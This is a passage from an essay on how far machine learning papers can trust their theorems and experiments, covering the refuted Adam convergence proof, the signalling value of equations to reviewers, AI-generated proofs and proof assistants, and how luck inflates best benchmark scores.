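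Kingma and Ba assumed in their analysis of Adam that every loss function is convex, that gradients and distances between weights stay within fixed limits, that the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, and that β₁ decays towards zero. Neural network losses are not convex, and they wrote that their analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems". In their experiments, Adam trained several networks faster than the optimizers they compared it with.

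### Why Adam can go the wrong way

About three years after the theorem appeared, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) refuted it in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* with a problem that has a single weight x, restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. On every third step the loss is Cx, where C is greater than 2, and on the other two steps it is −x. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1.

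With C = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves x by −0.3 and then twice by +0.1, so each round of three steps moves it 0.1 in the right direction. From the middle of the interval, it first reaches −1 in the eighth round and then stays between −1 and −0.8.

Reddi and colleagues set Adam's β₁ to 0 and its β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. With a learning rate of 0.1 again, Adam takes the following steps once v has settled into a repeating cycle.

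| Step in the cycle | Gradient | v | √v | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −0.105 |
| Second | −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.076 |
| Third | −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.097 |

The changes add up to about +0.068, so x drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval, and stays near it. The average v weights recent gradients so heavily that the large gradient mostly determines its own divisor. Dividing 3 by 2.86 gives a step only slightly larger than each small gradient's step, and the two small-gradient steps in each cycle together outweigh it. Adam then loses about 2 every three steps compared with the best choice, so its average regret never approaches zero.

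The table also shows where the proof went wrong. The proof adds up squared distances from the best weights, each multiplied by the latest change in √v/α, where α is the learning rate. To bound the total, Kingma and Ba in effect replaced each distance with the largest possible one. This is valid only if none of the changes is negative, so the effective learning rate, α/√v, must never rise. It never does in AdaGrad, an older method that keeps all past squared gradients. In Adam it rises whenever v falls quickly enough, and in this example it nearly triples between the first step of a cycle and the third.

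Engineers use a β₂ far above 0.1. With the default of 0.999, v stays close to 3.67 throughout the cycle, the three changes are about −0.157, +0.052 and +0.052, and x moves towards −1 as it should. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, which includes the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem of this type. With the usual settings, the large gradient has to be rarer and larger. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, they used a slope of 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again ended at +1. They had a practical reason to look for such cases, because people had seen training fail when a few rare batches carried large and informative gradients.

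Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, closed the remaining gap by proving that Adam fails on the three-step problem at every setting of β₁ and β₂, if C is close enough to 2. With Adam's default settings, their formulas allow C to exceed 2 by only about 0.00005, and ending up at the wrong end then adds less than 0.00004 to the average loss per step. This failure refutes a guarantee for all convex problems, but it is too small for an engineer to notice.

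### Adam without its theorem

Reddi and colleagues also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. In the example with C = 3, the two small steps shrink to about +0.035 each and x moves in the right direction. AMSGrad did somewhat better than Adam in their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. However, its convergence proof was faulty because it treated settings that change during training as if they were equal. Tran and Le found the error and repaired the proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019).

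Engineers mostly kept using Adam. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with it, and Meta and DeepSeek trained Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW, a close variant. The 2018 result applies to the settings used for all three models. According to Heilman and Mohanty, the Adam paper now has nearly 250,000 citations. In 2025 it won a test-of-time award from ICLR, the conference that had given Reddi and colleagues a best paper award in 2018.

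People kept using Adam after its theorem was proved wrong in 2018, which suggests that they weren't relying on the theorem by then. But Adam already had years of good results, so the theorem may still have contributed to its early success. Kingma and Ba's abstract described the regret bound as comparable to the best known results, which probably helped make a new method look trustworthy.

The Adam paper's conclusion went further: "The experiments confirm the analysis on the rate of convergence in convex problems." The theorem was false, and a few successful runs could not have confirmed it anyway, because it covered every possible sequence of convex losses. The experiments supported the more modest claim that Adam does well on problems like the ones tested, but the proof made this look like an instance of a general law.

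Other work also repeated the false theorem. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restated it and credited Kingma and Ba with the proof. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) still say that Adam's regret grows as √T, seven years after the counterexample.

### Later proofs under other conditions

Theorists have since proved that Adam converges under different assumptions. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then look for a problem on which Adam fails, whereas an engineer starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. The order matters in the example with C = 3, where Adam fails with β₂ = 0.1 but succeeds with β₂ = 0.999.

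They proved that for any fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. The losses need not be convex, but convergence here means only that Adam gets close to a point where the slope is zero, which need not be a minimum. Adam reaches such a point exactly only under an extra condition. Earlier proofs for Adam had assumed that gradients are bounded, which rules out some kinds of failure in advance.

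A longer version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), states how large β₂ must be. If the program shuffles n batches of training data, β₂ has to be within about 1/n^5.5 of 1. CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 gives 391 batches, so β₂ would have to be within 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The default is 0.999. Single-precision arithmetic would round the required value to 1, and Adam does not work with β₂ = 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that their threshold is the lowest possible, but the theorem as it stands does not cover Adam as people use it.

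Its qualitative implication, that smaller batches need a larger β₂, has matched practice better. They cite several studies of language models that found this. In one, on a model with 1.2 billion weights, the best β₂ fell from 0.999 with batches of 64 to 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more.

Another correct analysis, *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (2025), leads to a different choice of β₂. It derives a bound on a form of regret that gives old losses less weight. If the gradients do not depend on β₂, the bound is lowest when β₂ equals β₁². For β₁ = 0.9, this gives β₂ = 0.81, well below any commonly used value. The two results are compatible because they measure success differently, but an engineer choosing β₂ still needs an experiment to decide which to follow.

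### Four questions to ask about a theorem

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation "for making predictions or for getting a system to work". Readers need something easier to check. Four questions cover most cases, and the Adam theorem illustrates how to use them.

1. Do the assumptions hold in the experiments? For Adam they held only in part. Kingma and Ba tested it on logistic regression, which is convex, and shrank the learning rate as the theorem requires. Their neural networks were not convex. Engineers also keep β₁ constant, although the theorem needs it to decay, a mismatch that *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) set out to remove for AMSGrad and another variant.

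2. Does the bound say anything when one puts numbers in? Suppose that no gradient or distance exceeds 1. For convex losses, regret can then never exceed 1 per step for each weight, so a bound is informative only if it is below the number of steps. With the default settings and the decay rate that Kingma and Ba suggest for β₁, the last term of their bound is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for each weight. Even if the theorem had been true, it would have said nothing about any training run short enough to finish.

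3. Did the theorem lead to the method? Kingma and Ba say that they combined the strengths of AdaGrad and RMSProp, which already used a running average of squared gradients and came from lecture slides. They recommend their default settings because these worked on the problems they tested. Convex theory deserves some indirect credit, since it had produced AdaGrad.

4. Would the paper's main claim survive without the theorem? The main claim was that Adam trains models efficiently with little tuning, and it did survive.

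The fourth question identifies spurious theorems, while the others help to judge how far to rely on a theorem. A theorem that fails the first question isn't necessarily spurious. The convex bound that Schaipp and colleagues used to choose learning rates for language models also fails it, but their paper would have lost its point without the bound. The third question can be hard to answer because authors usually present their work in logical order and leave out how they arrived at it. The fourth question isn't useful for a paper whose main claim is the theorem itself, such as the later proofs about Adam. For such a paper, the second question matters most.

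### What the mathematics is good for

One argument for mathematics in applied papers is that notation can be clearer than prose. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1947 that expressing mathematical ideas in prose takes "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type", as quoted in Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*. For example, a programmer can tell almost exactly what to do from Adam's three lines of notation, whereas "divide by the typical size of recent gradients" could describe a dozen algorithms. Heilman and Mohanty have to specify which version of RMSProp they mean, because programs with that name differ in whether they include momentum and where they add the small constant.

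Precision also makes mistakes easier to find. Kingma and Ba stated their claim so exactly that others could find the faulty step and refute the theorem with a one-line problem. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, so the researchers who tested it had to try more than one definition. A false theorem probably does less harm than a vague explanation if somebody checks the theorem, but that can take a long time, as it did with the Adam proof, even when thousands of people cite the paper.

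Idealized theorems can also guide intuition, as in the Adam paper. The theory of AdaGrad predicts an advantage when most gradients are zero most of the time, as happens with rare words. Kingma and Ba expected Adam to share this advantage, a prediction that could have failed, and tested it on movie reviews represented by the 10,000 most frequent words. Adam converged as fast as AdaGrad, and both beat gradient descent with momentum. The counterexample also guides intuition. Reddi and colleagues pointed out that it helps explain why a large β₂ is advisable.

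None of this justifies presenting a theorem about one problem as support for results on another. Lipton and Steinhardt call mathematics essential for precision, but they want authors to make clear how the formal and informal claims relate. They commend the paper that introduced dropout for confining its speculation about sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". Authors could label an idealized theorem just as clearly. Lipton and Steinhardt also concede that high standards can slow research down, and they would rather see a good idea published in a paper that ignores their advice than not published at all.

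Muon is a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. In *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual convex theory, which allows losses with sharp corners, can explain Muon's success. Their test problem has two weights, a and b, and the loss c|a + b| + |a − b|, with c between 0 and 1. The second term is steeper, so it determines the sign of both gradients. Without momentum, and from almost any starting point, Muon raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount at every step. The sum a + b therefore never changes, although it must reach zero to minimize the loss.

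They found a modification that guarantees convergence and tested it on an image network and a language model with 206 million weights. It made both worse. They concluded that this theory is the wrong one for Muon, and did not recommend the modified version. They think the explanation more likely lies in the smoothness of real losses, which their example lacks.

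## What do equations signal to readers and reviewers?

Few papers test a theory as openly as Parshakova and colleagues tested theirs, so readers usually have to decide for themselves how far to trust a paper. Its proofs could take days to check, and a reviewer may have several such papers at once. A tempting shortcut is to treat the mathematics itself as a sign of quality, because it takes effort and training to produce.

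A theorem can act as what economists call a signal, something that takes effort to produce and helps others judge a quality they cannot observe. It is informative only if good papers contain one more often than weak papers do. Suppose that half of all submissions are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones contain a theorem. A paper with a theorem then has a 75% chance of being good, and a paper without one has a 33% chance, so a busy reviewer would be right to take the theorem into account without reading it. But authors notice what reviewers reward, and if weak papers start to include theorems as often as good ones, the chance is 50% with or without a theorem, and authors have spent a lot of time writing unnecessary proofs.

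The argument depends on whether readers respond to mathematics they have not checked and whether papers with more mathematics are better. Researchers can investigate both questions.

### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) tested readers with a meaningless equation. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that many people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. All reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a PhD) and some experience of reading research.

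Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about how fishers and turtle hunters in the Torres Strait share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation adapted from a study of reaction times, described as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither original abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

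On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The difference depended on the field of their degree. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the averages and spread that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
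| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson's summary counts medicine among the fields without the effect, but the 16 people in that group are too few to show that, and the data would also fit an effect as large as the one in the humanities. The evidence for mathematics, science and technology is better, and makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. Experience of reading research did not seem to reduce the effect. People who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

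Eriksson presumes that people without mathematical skills find it hard to judge an equation critically, but he did not test this, and science graduates may differ from the other participants in more than mathematical skill. He cites a similar 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not.

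In Eriksson's study, a meaningless equation in an abstract had no effect on readers with the kind of degree most machine learning researchers have, so such an equation would probably not impress them. The science graduates in the study only had to notice that the equation referred to nothing in the text. The theorems that critics call mathiness are harder to see through. Their symbols are defined, their proofs may be correct, and a reader may have to follow several pages before noticing that the theorem and the experiments concern different problems. An expert on image recognition who has to judge a proof about random processes may be in much the same position as a sociologist. The faulty proof in the Adam paper stood for about three years, although most people who used Adam had technical training.

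### Equations and reproducibility

One measure of a paper's quality is whether someone else can get its method to work from the description alone. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Edward Raff (2019) analysed his own attempts to do this with 255 papers published since 1984. He made these attempts between 2012 and 2017, mostly while building a software library, and did not look at the authors' code. He generally counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). He then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success.

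Papers with more equations per page were less likely to work (p = 0.004, so a difference this large would be rare if equations had nothing to do with success). Neither the number of proofs nor Raff's impression of whether a paper looked intimidating made a significant difference. The result for equations is not very secure, because running 26 tests can be expected to produce an occasional small p-value by luck. A common correction for this would require a value below about 0.002.

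Raff considered two explanations. Papers with many equations might describe more difficult algorithms, but he found no significant evidence of that. They might also be harder to read, and he did find a link there. Papers he could implement after a single reading averaged 2.25 equations per page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest. He concluded that the most readable papers use equations sparingly. However, he measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program, so the measure partly reflects whether he succeeded.

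A paper's emphasis on theory was much more strongly linked to failed reproduction (p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹). Raff reproduced 66 of the 80 papers he classed as empirical (83%), 65 of the 91 he classed as balancing theory and experiment (71%), and 31 of the 84 he classed as theory (37%). The theory papers all proposed an algorithm, so none was purely theoretical.

These numbers are weaker evidence against mathematics than they seem. Raff classified a paper with proofs as "balanced" rather than "theory" if it also contained ablation studies, a complete account of its hyperparameters, a discussion of practical implementation, or experiments on data from a working product. The "theory" papers therefore had none of these, and a method is hard to reproduce without knowing its settings. Comparing the empirical papers with the balanced ones is a fairer test of the mathematics, and the gap of 11 percentage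 points between them could easily be due to chance.

Raff also stresses that he made every attempt himself. As a student he had avoided most advanced mathematics courses and used programming to make up for it, so a mathematician might have found the same equations helpful. His success also varied by subject, from 27 of 28 deep learning papers to none of the six Bayesian ones, and he warns that he is not an expert in every topic.

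An equation can define exactly what a method should achieve and still omit details a reader needs to implement it. Raff recalled that many of the papers he failed to reproduce gave a loss function but not its gradient, which a programmer needs for training. When he worked out the gradient himself, his results did not match the published ones. Other papers used ambiguous notation or omitted a setting that turned out to make a big difference.

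On this evidence, a reviewer who takes equations as a sign that a method will work is relying on an uninformative or slightly misleading signal. Papers with more mathematics may still have other virtues, such as originality, which Raff did not measure.

### The look of an accepted paper

Computer vision researchers have long joked that reviewers judge papers by their appearance. *Paper Gestalt* (2010), a satire written under the pseudonym Carven von Bearnensquash, develops the joke using real data. It describes a program that sees only an image of a paper's pages, shrunk until the text is unreadable. The program learned from 1,196 papers accepted at three leading conferences and 665 papers from workshops held alongside them, which stood in for rejected papers because those were not available. When the program was strict enough to discard half of the workshop papers, it also discarded about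 15% of the conference papers.

The satire lists "sophisticated mathematical expressions" among the marks of a good paper, because they make its authors appear smart. It includes a real theorem about boosting, with a note that the theorem does not affect the program, and then prints Maxwell's equations "purely for aesthetic purpose". The program gave the paper an 88.4% chance of being good. Lipton and Steinhardt introduced the term "spurious theorem" eight years later.

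Jia-Bin Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, repeated the exercise with a neural network, 5,618 conference papers and 1,503 workshop papers. The network correctly classified 92% of the papers from the most recent conference, but a program that always answered "good" would have scored about 80%, because that share of the papers came from the main conference. The network could also reject half of the workshop papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the conference papers, which guessing could not do.

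Huang made heat maps showing which parts of the page most influenced the network. A last page that the text did not fill and the lack of a picture on the first page counted most against a paper. Equations, tables and colourful images counted in its favour. The network gave Huang's own paper a 97.4% chance of being bad, which he blamed on its incomplete pages.

Neither study shows that equations sway reviewers, because neither removed the equations from a paper to see whether the verdict changed. Workshop papers also tend to differ from conference papers in length and polish, regardless of what reviewers prefer, and many were never submitted to the main conference. Programs of this kind can easily rely on irrelevant clues. When Huang left the printed headers on the first page, which revealed where a paper had appeared, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. *PaperScorer* (2026), a later attempt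 to predict acceptance, notes that the 2018 evidence mixed appearance with cues about authors and venue. Its own results suggest that appearance helps with prediction, but the text remained readable, so they cannot separate the effect of appearance from that of the text.

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) reports on a program that predicted whether a paper would be accepted, using the draft's words and 22 simple features. The researchers left out one feature at a time and found that the number of theorems or equations was among those that contributed most to the program's accuracy. This shows that the number helped predict acceptance, but not whether more equations made acceptance more or less likely.

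*Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2019) did find that accepted papers in the same collection were harder to read and contained more jargon than rejected ones. It measured reading difficulty with two standard formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Both differences held for authors in the United States and for those elsewhere.

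This fits the idea that reviewers reward difficulty, but heavy jargon may instead have been a sign that a paper was on a fashionable subject. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière took their list of AI jargon from three online glossaries, two of which cover machine learning and deep learning. In those years, words connected with neural networks were associated with acceptance, and words connected with logic and knowledge-based systems were associated with rejection. The study covered only titles, abstracts and introductions, because formulas in the rest of a paper would have interfered with the analysis, so its result concerns prose and not equations.

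The features that make a paper look serious have also changed. For *Attention is All They Need* (2022), Goree, Appleby and colleagues interviewed 12 veteran researchers and examined several decades of papers on computer vision and neighbouring fields. They found that most vision papers of the 1980s and 1990s used mathematical arguments based on the geometry of a pinhole camera and reported no performance measurements. At a conference debate in 1999, Olivier Faugeras defended rigorous geometry as a better foundation for the field than empirical work, which he considered unfalsifiable. One interviewee recalled that a 2003 paper of hers had hardly any comparisons with competing methods, which reviewers would probably demand today.

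The 2012 ImageNet paper supported its claims with a table of results, with the best score in bold, and thousands of papers followed its example. At CVPR, the largest vision conference, the share of papers with at least one table rose from 75% in 2013 to 95% in 2021, and the average number of tables per paper rose from two to four. The two satires reflect this change. Von Bearnensquash listed large, confusing tables among the marks of a bad paper in 2010, but by 2018 Huang's network scored papers higher for detailed tables.

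Goree and colleagues say that neural network researchers had to compare their methods by experiment because theory offered too few guarantees. But a big table of results can also be a signal, as a theorem can, because it is expensive to produce. The field may have replaced a signal that required mathematical training with one that requires money. One person Goree's team interviewed tells students to avoid crowded problems, where they cannot match the computing power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

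### What reviewers ask for

Authors' experiences with reviewers differ. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), Raff says that reviewers asked him more than once to add mathematics to a paper, and he jokes that math is "like catnip for reviewers". This agrees with the advice Lipton's colleague gave him as a student. Raff thinks mathematics may make a paper seem more scientific, and he calls the pressure to add it a cultural problem, given what he found about equations and reproducibility.

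Jonathan Frankle, in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"* (2019), describes a different experience with his first machine learning paper. He and Michael Carbin had found that small image networks contain much smaller networks that can reach the same accuracy when trained on their own. The work was entirely empirical and had no direct application. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2018, but a largely similar version won a best paper award at ICLR in 2019.

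Frankle says the main difference was thirty pages of additional experiments. The NeurIPS reviewers had worried that he had picked hyperparameters by hand to make the effect appear, and he thought the worry was fair, since he had mostly used networks he had designed himself instead of standard ones. The new experiments showed that the effect did not depend on a lucky choice of settings. He concludes that the community "is skeptical and values rigor", by which he means careful experiments. He also calls acceptance a lottery and warns that his experience may not be typical. Thirty pages of experiments take a lot of work, as a long proof does, but these answered a specific objection, so reviewers could judge them on their content.

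Experimental checks can also become a ritual. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that when people treat such checks as universal requirements, authors become preoccupied with "rigor signaling through their methods" and neglect work that earns them no credit, including better theory. The post warns that AI reviewing tools could make this worse even if they only inform human reviewers, because authors will produce more of whatever the tools reward.

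A proper test of the signalling argument would apply Eriksson's design to machine learning reviewers. Some would receive the original paper and others the same paper with a correct but irrelevant theorem added, so any difference in their scores would be due to the theorem. None of these studies did this. Eriksson varied the mathematics but asked online workers about social science, and the studies of machine learning papers compared papers that also differed in many other ways. Several experienced authors believe that mathematics impresses machine learning reviewers, which is plausible, but the evidence consists of correlations and anecdotes.

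### When AI writes the theorems

The signalling argument depends on theorems being hard to produce, and AI is making them easier to produce. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents for research in machine learning theory. They gave it nine questions from five open problems posed at COLT 2026, a conference on learning theory. It solved two in full and made partial progress on the other seven. It produced 22 theorems, each taking between 8 and 91 hours.

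The agents first survey the literature and choose up to three approaches to a question. For each, they fix an exact statement to prove, with all its assumptions. One agent then sketches the proof as a graph that leads from the assumptions through intermediate results to the theorem. Another checks whether each intermediate result is strong enough for the steps that rely on it. Further agents prove the results one at a time and assemble the text, and separate reviewing agents check every stage. When a proof fails, the system decides whether the fault lies in a single step, the plan or the statement. It may change the statement only if the fault lies there, and it must then record the new theorem as a variant of the original question.

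These records matter because it is often easier to prove something about a different problem. One of the nine questions was about breaking a three-dimensional array of numbers into a sum of simple pieces. The usual methods start from random values and repeatedly adjust three tables of numbers. The question was whether these methods can get permanently stuck even when allowed more pieces than necessary. According to one of VALG's theorems, they do with a probability of at least 1/4, leaving at least three quarters of the array (measured by squared size) unexplained.

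However, VALG had modified the methods for this theorem. One of the three tables could never leave the small space in which it happened to start, and most of the array lay outside that space. This restriction makes failure almost inevitable, so the theorem reveals little about the methods people use. VALG labelled the result partial progress, and a separate agent gave it 2.25 out of 10. An author who mentioned the restriction only in passing could have presented the same theorem as an answer to the open question.

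Even one of the two complete solutions involves a judgement about relevance. The problem comes from research on how to tune algorithms, whose performance can jump at certain settings. A jump occurs where a random combination of given functions equals zero, and theorists want the chance of a jump in a short interval to be small. That chance depends on how one scales the functions. One example is the combination α₁ + α₂θ/δ, where θ is the setting, δ is a fixed number, and α₁ and α₂ are random numbers between −1 and 1. The chance that it equals zero for some θ between 0 and 0.01 is 0.25% if δ is 1, but 25% if δ is 0.01.

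The question was which rule for scaling the functions guarantees a limit on this chance. VALG proved such a limit for functions that include the constant 1 and whose building blocks stay between −1 and 1. The proof can be correct even if experts disagree about whether this is the natural rule. Zhang, Tang and colleagues say it remains open whether one can always put the functions in this form without making some of the quantities in the limit very large.

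They also complain that today's AI systems fill their proofs with too many symbols and bury the central idea, so experts have to work much harder to check them. Dense notation used to be laborious for authors as well as readers, but now an author can produce it with almost no effort while the reader's work has increased. In the example with 60% and 20%, weak papers could include theorems as often as other papers, and a theorem would no longer help a reviewer judge a paper.

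### What a proof assistant can check

VALG's theorems went through AI reviewers and a rough human audit. A proof assistant such as Lean provides a stricter check. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe AI4SLT, a 2026 project that did this for part of statistical learning theory. People planned the proofs, and AI helped write them in Lean. The library includes some of the field's standard tools, such as theorems about how close functions of normally distributed numbers stay to their average, and exact rates for how fast least-squares regression improves with more data. The work exposed unstated assumptions and missing steps in the usual textbook versions.

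Checking the proof in Lean would have caught the error in the Adam paper, because the faulty step would have needed a proof. But if the theorem had been true, Lean would have accepted it even though it had little to do with training a neural network. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Someone has to compare the two, and researchers are now building AI tools to help find mismatches.

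In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), Charles-Albert Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, considers what purpose papers still serve once correct proofs take almost no effort to produce. He wrote it in November 2026, after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed mathematics journals and that several no longer consider new manuscripts. One blog post about the Navier–Stokes proof was titled "AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)". Lehalle takes this criticism seriously because a Lean script does not convey why anyone wanted the result, and it mixes the main reasoning with routine detail.

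In Lehalle's account, a paper consists of a choice of problem and angle, a chain of reasoning, and arguments that support each link. Authors can leave the supporting arguments to a machine, but they still have to explain their choice and their reasoning. For example, one can prove Pythagoras's theorem by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles. Both proofs are correct, but they connect the theorem to different parts of mathematics and suggest different ways to continue. He also wants authors to point out the weak links, where a better argument would strengthen the result, and the strong ones, which others could reuse.

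He argues that referees already spend most of their effort on such matters, since few papers settle a question that everyone agrees is important. When he submitted one paper, the discussion was mostly about whether to split it into a theoretical part and an application. With another, it was about whether to use the language of probability or of differential equations. Nobody questioned either paper's proofs. He quotes the mathematician André Joyal, who predicted in 2018 that proof assistants would free the referee "to decide if the result is interesting or not" and thought this a better use of a referee's time.

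Lehalle's distinction seems right, but he is less convincing when he calls it an illusion that a machine could find important problems by itself. He argues that a formal system cannot reach a new problem, because the problem lies outside everything modelled so far. But language models also work with informal text, and VALG already proposes its own angles and theorem statements. Its designers do recommend that human experts approve these choices, because judging a question's value depends heavily on expertise. Language models can also write persuasive explanations of why a problem matters, so a good story about a theorem could become as easy to produce as the theorem, and as poor a signal of quality.

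Machine learning has an advantage over pure mathematics because experiments can help show whether a theorem is relevant. If a theorem is supposed to explain how networks train, researchers can derive a prediction from it and test it, as Schaipp and colleagues did with their convex bound. A proof assistant cannot replace that step, and readers judging the theorem's relevance have to look at how well the prediction was derived and tested.

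## How rigorous are the field's experiments?

Only sound experiments can show whether a theorem is relevant. Most machine learning papers contain no theorem, and the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the best published score on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase it takes from Moritz Hardt.

### Exploring and confirming

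In confirmatory research, scientists state a hypothesis and fix the experiment's design before they run the test. In exploratory research, they look for patterns in something they know little about, and the patterns may suggest hypotheses. Both are useful, but a pattern found by searching needs a new test, because a long search will turn up some patterns by chance.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that most experimental papers in machine learning are exploratory but look confirmatory. An inventor changes a method, checks the score and changes it again until it outperforms competing methods. The final table then looks like a test of whether the new method is better, but the inventor chose the datasets and settings along the way and usually knows the new method much better than the others. Herrmann and colleagues cite work by Nießl and others on predicting survival times, in which varying the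 datasets, the measure of success and the way of averaging could give almost any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank.

They want more exploration aimed at insight, such as the random-label experiments, as well as separate confirmatory studies. In a neutral comparison, researchers compare existing methods that they know about equally well and have no method of their own to promote. They fix the datasets and the analysis beforehand. In a replication, researchers try to reach an earlier paper's conclusion again.

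Even an honest comparison of scores doesn't show which change caused an improvement. Suppose researchers add a new kind of layer to a network, train it for longer and use a better learning rate, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The layer may have produced the whole gain or none of it. It may even have lowered accuracy by half a point, which the longer training made up for. An engineer can still use all three changes together, but someone who wants to put the layer into a different network has learned almost nothing about whether it will help.

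### How much of a best score is luck?

A higher score may also be due to chance rather than a better method. Suppose twenty methods each have a true accuracy of 90%, and researchers score each one on 10,000 test items. The standard error of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 0.56 points, above the true value. A paper reporting that score, about 90.6%, would appear to show progress even though all twenty methods are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes the general point that when all the models are equal, the bias in the best score comes entirely from selection.

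In practice the errors aren't independent, because everyone uses the same test set and some items are hard for every method. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, split a measured score into the method's true accuracy and an accidental bias from the items that happened to be in the test set. A hard test set that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison, because only the part of the bias that differs between methods can change their order.

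If ρ is the correlation between two methods' errors, the advantage of the luckiest method shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). If each method gets 1,000 items wrong and any two share 775 of those errors, the correlation is 0.75 and the advantage falls from 0.56 to 0.28 points. So a shared test set helps considerably, but a gain of 0.2 points could still be due to luck.

Scores on small test sets are much noisier. Language model developers have often reported scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where each correct answer adds 3.3 points. If twenty models could each solve 30% of such problems and their errors were independent, the highest score would typically be about 16 points above the average by chance. Scores also vary because models generate answers with some randomness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports running nine models 20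 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 5 to 15 points.

### Audits of method papers

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, examined how often papers try to rule out luck. They reviewed 121 papers that proposed a new method for learning from labelled examples, all from the 2017 NIPS conference, where Rahimi gave his alchemy talk. They checked only whether each step of the argument was present, not whether the statistics were correct.

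| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test on real data | 120 of 121 | 99% |
| A comparison with naive guessing | 11 of 121 | 9% |
| A comparison with a state-of-the-art method | 66 of 121 | 55% |
| Confidence intervals for performance | 39 of 121 | 32% |
| A formal statistical comparison | 4 of 120 | 3% |

None of the 39 papers with confidence intervals explained how the authors calculated them. Király and colleagues found "at best 2" complete arguments that a new method outperforms suitable alternatives.

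Some of these criteria are stricter than others. Király and colleagues are most troubled by the lack of naive baselines. They write that without one, a new method and its rivals could all be worse than guessing. That is possible in principle, but readers already know that guessing among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. According to their table, neither of the two successful papers included such a baseline. The reviewers also often disagreed about what counts as a state-of-the-art rival. The finding about formal comparisons is harder to dismiss, since almost no paper showed that its gain was larger than chance would produce.

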